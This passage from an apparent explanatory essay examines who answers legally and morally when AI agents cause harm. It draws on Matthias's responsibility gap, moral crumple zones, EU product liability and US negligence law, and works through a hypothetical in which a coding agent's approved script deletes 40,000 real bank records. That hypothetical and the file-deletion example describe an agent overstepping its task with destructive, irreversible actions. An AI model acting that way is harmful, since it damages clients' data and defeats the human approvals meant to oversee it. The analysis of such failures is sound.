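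| What triggers the rule | Examples | Bank's loan model | Bank's coding agent | AI that builds frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on a person | UK Act, California's decision rules, China's Article 24 | Covered, with exemptions | Covered only if it takes part in such decisions | Not covered |
| Developer's size or computing power | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Not covered | Duties fall on the developer of its model | Partly covered, through internal use |
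| Agent's permissions | Singapore's framework | Not covered | Covered, but voluntary | Not its purpose |

Rules based on effects suit the loan applicant best, because the same protection applies to a simple points system and a neural network. But if the coding agent deletes the customer database, the rules on human involvement would not apply, because the agent hasn't made a decision about anyone. The bank would still have a duty under data protection law to keep personal data secure.

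A threshold based on revenue or computing power is easy to state and spares small companies. It is also the only one of the three that has covered AI-led development so far. But training keeps getting more efficient, so a threshold set at a fixed number of operations covers fewer and fewer of the models that matter. A revenue threshold stays useful for longer, but it doesn't show what a particular model can do. Lawmakers could use revenue to decide which companies are bound and capability tests to decide which models are. However, METR had trouble judging whether Anthropic had crossed its own warning threshold, which suggests that the tests would be disputed.

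Permissions are the best guide to what a coding agent can damage. A model that is fairly harmless in a test folder becomes dangerous when it has the password to a live database, and neither its training cost nor its maker's revenue reflects the difference. Permissions are also hard to regulate, because a programmer can change them in seconds and an outside inspector would see only what the logs recorded. The ICO's questions about agent identity and tamper-evident records are therefore more important than they look. With reliable logs, a regulator could require companies to show that agents must pass a tested check before taking any irreversible action on other people's money or records, and could later find out whether the check was applied.

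## Who is responsible for what an autonomous system does

Good records can show what an agent did without settling who should answer for it. The best-known argument that sometimes nobody should comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It runs roughly like this:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
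2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has that control. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, and if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
3. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned as well as on its original program, so its makers can't predict or prevent particular actions.
4. Often the operator can't supervise the machine either, because it works too fast or has more information than any person.
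5. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible.

Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so they miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the learning method was sound and that nobody could have foreseen this particular wait. Matthias thinks society won't give up such machines, so it has to find another way to deal with the harm.

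Matthias's argument fits today's systems imperfectly. He worried most about machines that keep learning while in use, whereas the bank's loan model stops learning when its training ends. But nobody can work out the model's rules from its parameters, and a coding agent constantly handles files and requests that nobody tested it on, so his premise that people can't predict what the machine will do still holds for particular actions.

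### Answering for the decision to deploy

People can have control over a system even when they can't predict a particular action. A company can often predict how frequently a system will go wrong without knowing when. A bank that knows its automated check will let a harmful action through every few days, and still gives its agents access to live customer records, has chosen to take that risk.

Matthias dismisses figures of this kind because a statistic is no guarantee against error. That seems wrong. We blame drunk drivers because they knew the risk, even though they didn't know whether they would hit anyone.

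In a footnote, Matthias concedes that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a lift without proper warnings, but calls this "a different point". The important difference is that the decision to deploy can be reasonable. Suppose a hospital uses a diagnostic program that saves many lives, and the hospital tells patients the program's error rate and checks it regularly. A wrong diagnosis may then be nobody's fault. Pointing to the decision to deploy therefore closes the responsibility gap only when someone was careless.

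The remaining gap is less alarming than it sounds, because "responsible" can mean several things. Blame requires fault. Answerability is a duty to explain what happened and justify one's part in it. Liability is a legal duty to pay, which the law sometimes imposes without fault. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also argues that the gap is "not one problem", and separates culpability from moral accountability, public accountability and the active duty to prevent harm. The careful hospital may owe the patient an explanation and compensation even if it deserves no blame.

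In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that the person in charge of an AI agent must answer for what it does, even without being at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Before the agent starts work, the paper proposes, that person should set its rules, its limits and its reasons for stopping to ask. They should then inspect the results and revise the rules. In one example, a research leader's agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If the agent sent unpublished results to a journalist, the leader could fairly say that nobody can check every message, but would still have to explain why the rules didn't cover confidential work.

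This is a good account of what a person in charge owes, provided they had the opportunity. A junior programmer who takes over an agent with its permissions already set has not had that opportunity.

### Moral crumple zones

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares some human operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. These operators protect the technological system instead, because the nearest operator takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control.

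During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators shut off the pumps supplying emergency cooling water. The press blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generators, and the level of the tank the operators relied on instead was misleading because it stayed full. Managers had also chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with a pipe that had been causing trouble for weeks.

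Elish sees the same pattern in the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators then reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber. The driver had been looking down shortly before the crash, so a person in a crumple zone can be partly at fault, but the complaint is that they also take the blame for what others did.

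Elish writes about public blame in the United States, not legal liability, and accepts that the pattern isn't universal. When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame fell on its software, partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiries.

A programmer who approves an agent's commands is in much the same position as the operators at Three Mile Island. The prompt may show only the name of a script, but after an accident the log will record the programmer's approval. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command, so an employer that relies on approval prompts should expect such mistakes from any programmer, and firing the one who made the mistake would not make them less likely.

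Naming a human "owner" for each agent, as management guidance now often recommends, can have the same effect. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a commentary, objects that the owner may be an employee who didn't design the system, can't fully inspect it and has little power to stop it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sensibly recommends assigning responsibility only where control exists. If the programmer can't see what a command will affect, or has no time to intervene, the company should provide the missing information or time, or move the responsibility to whoever has them. A programmer who had the script open and the time to read it, and approved it anyway, deserves some of the blame.

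### Meaningful human control

A concept from the debate on autonomous weapons gives a more systematic test of whether anyone is in a position to take responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
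- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person in its design or use who understands it and can properly take moral responsibility.

They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough by itself, since a person can be there just to press a button.

According to Baum and colleagues, a system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. Suppose the bank wants to refuse only people who are unlikely to repay. A model trained on the mislabelled loans would not track the bank's reason, because it would refuse some applicants no matter how likely they were to repay.

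A system can also respond to immediate reasons and miss the wider ones behind them. Baum and colleagues describe a self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly but ignores the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Coding agents often fail in the same way. An agent asked to delete old files might delete a colleague's too, missing the user's unstated wish to leave other people's work alone.

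To trace responsibility, somebody has to know what the system can do and how it tends to fail, and be able to act on that knowledge. They don't need to understand every parameter. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests a simple test for software teams, which is to ask each person separately when they think an agent needs human approval. If the answers are inconsistent, the team doesn't share an understanding of who is responsible.

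The framework does not specify whose reasons a system should track. The bank wants profitable loans, the applicant wants to be assessed fairly, and the regulator wants no discrimination. A loan model can track the bank's reasons well without tracking those of the applicant or the regulator. The two conditions are therefore more useful for detecting a lack of control than for showing that the people in control are using it well.

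### Product liability in the European Union

Courts can order someone to pay for harm without finding anyone morally to blame. Under product liability law, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly extends this rule to software, including AI systems. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and an update that substantially modifies an older product counts as a new release.

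Matthias's argument is hard to sustain under the directive. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after release. According to the directive's explanatory text, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard when most of the evidence is on the manufacturer's servers. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume that the product was defective if:

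- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm
- the harm came from an obvious malfunction in reasonably foreseeable use

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

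Manufacturers keep one defence that resembles the responsibility gap. In most cases they can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer might raise this defence about the flaw behind a particular action by an agent. It ought to fail if the developer's own tests had revealed that general kind of failure, but no court has yet ruled on the point under the new directive.

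Only natural persons can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not property used exclusively for work or data used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination alone, so an applicant whom the loan model wrongly refuses can't claim under it.

A second law might have helped people outside those limits. The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 covered fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims that product liability doesn't cover therefore still depend mostly on national law.

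### Negligence and agency law in the United States

American claims over AI agents mostly fall under state law, and negligence is the usual starting point. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the harm as a result. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for the second part. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

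B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose daily backups cost a company $1,000 a year, and without them an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $200,000 loss. The expected loss is $4,000 a year, more than the backups cost, so skipping them looks careless. An officer deciding whether to check a refusal may think only of the consequences for themselves, but L includes the harm to other people.

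Negligence also depends on foresight. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and don't require the defendant to have foreseen exactly how it would happen. That makes it hard for a company to rely on Matthias's third premise.

Agency law makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense, because the law requires an agent to be a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law from 2006, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. So an employer is liable if a human employee carelessly deletes a customer's database, but if an AI agent does the same thing, the customer may have to prove that some person was careless in choosing, configuring or supervising it.

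SmarterArticles describes a proposal from a group at Harvard to classify AI agents the way medieval English law classified dogs, foxes and wolves, so that liability falls on whoever actually controls the agent. U.S. Senator Mark Warner wants agents to operate like fiduciaries, who must put their client's interests first, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

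A software company can itself be an agent in the legal sense. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let a job applicant's discrimination claim against Workday proceed, on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to its screening tools. The judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

### Companies that blame the software

The clearest decided case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which the airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. A British Columbia tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information,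 but it is hard to see why a company should be less responsible when its software takes actions.

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered a trading program that had sold one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market price after a fault on an exchange. Most of the judges decided whether the seller knew of the buyers' mistake by looking at what the programmer had known when writing the program. This approach worked because the program was deterministic and did exactly what its code specified. It doesn't settle whose knowledge counts when nobody wrote the rule that a system followed.

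Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault.

Regulators in the United Kingdom take a similar position. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, the DRCF's March 2026 paper on agents says that "my agent did it" is no defence and that an organisation's legal responsibility is the same however autonomous its agent is. On 30 October the four regulators published a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing laws and regulations apply to personal AI agents. On 16 November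 they sent ministers a letter (DRCF, 2026) that sets out what they expect of firms launching such agents.

This position concerns duties that companies already have, such as those in consumer and data protection law. It doesn't settle how to divide the cost between companies. The March paper calls this the "many hands problem", because the provider of the model, the provider of the system built on it and the deployer may each contribute to the same harm.

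### A coding agent deletes a client's data

Suppose a bank hires a software firm to maintain its online loan form. The firm's programmer tells a coding agent to "clear out the old test applications". The agent writes a script, and the programmer approves a prompt for permission to run "cleanup.py". The script deletes 40,000 real applications along with the test ones, and the latest backup is three weeks old.

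The programmer owes the firm reasonable care and an honest account of what happened. How much blame they deserve depends on what they could have found out. If one click would have shown a list of the records to be deleted, approving without looking was careless. If the prompt showed only the script's name and the firm expected hundreds of approvals a day, most of the fault is not the programmer's. The bank would probably not sue the programmer personally, because the firm is liable for its employees' negligence at work and is better able to pay.

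The firm owes the bank the most. It probably promised in its contract to work competently and take care with the data, so the bank may not need to prove anything about how the agent works. The contract may also cap the damages. If the bank sued for negligence, it would point to the firm's decision to let an agent change a live database without a recent backup, which would support the claim even if the programmer had done nothing wrong. The firm also has to help restore what it can. Where the GDPR applies, losing personal data can be a data breach, so the firm must tell the bank without undue delay, and the bank normally has 72 hours to notify the authority. The bank may have to bear part of the loss if it should have kept its own copies.

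The company that developed the model and the coding agent owes the software firm whatever its terms of service promise, and such terms usually exclude many claims and limit damages. Its liability to the bank is much less certain because they have no contract. The bank can't rely on the EU directive, since it is a company and used the data professionally. In the United States, the bank could argue that the agent's design was defective because the prompt hid what the script would do, or that the developer was negligent in releasing it.

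American courts don't agree on when software counts as a product, and they may treat the lost data as purely financial harm, which negligence law often doesn't compensate. The developer would also argue that the real cause was the programmer's approval or the firm's decision to give the agent access. The argument about approval looks weak. Developers know that users approve nearly every prompt, so they should expect a careless click. The argument about access is stronger, because the developer didn't choose to connect the agent to a live database.

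*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also concludes that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. Here, it would probably be fair for the firm to compensate the bank, then recover part of the money from the developer if the agent's safeguards had failed in a way the developer's tests predicted. At present, the firm's contract with the developer might rule out that recovery.

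If an agent released in the EU after 9 December 2026 deleted a student's family photos, the student could claim against the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The court might presume a defect if the deletion was an obvious malfunction. The court could reduce the award if the student had carelessly approved the deletion, and there might be no loss to compensate if the student could restore the photos for free.

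All of these claims depend on good records. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that records can't support a judgement about liability unless they show who controlled each part of the work, what evidence was available and when somebody could have intervened. For the deleted applications, the firm would need to keep the exact prompt, the script, the agent's permissions and the name of whoever set them. If it kept only the approval, nobody could prove anyone's part in the accident except the programmer's.
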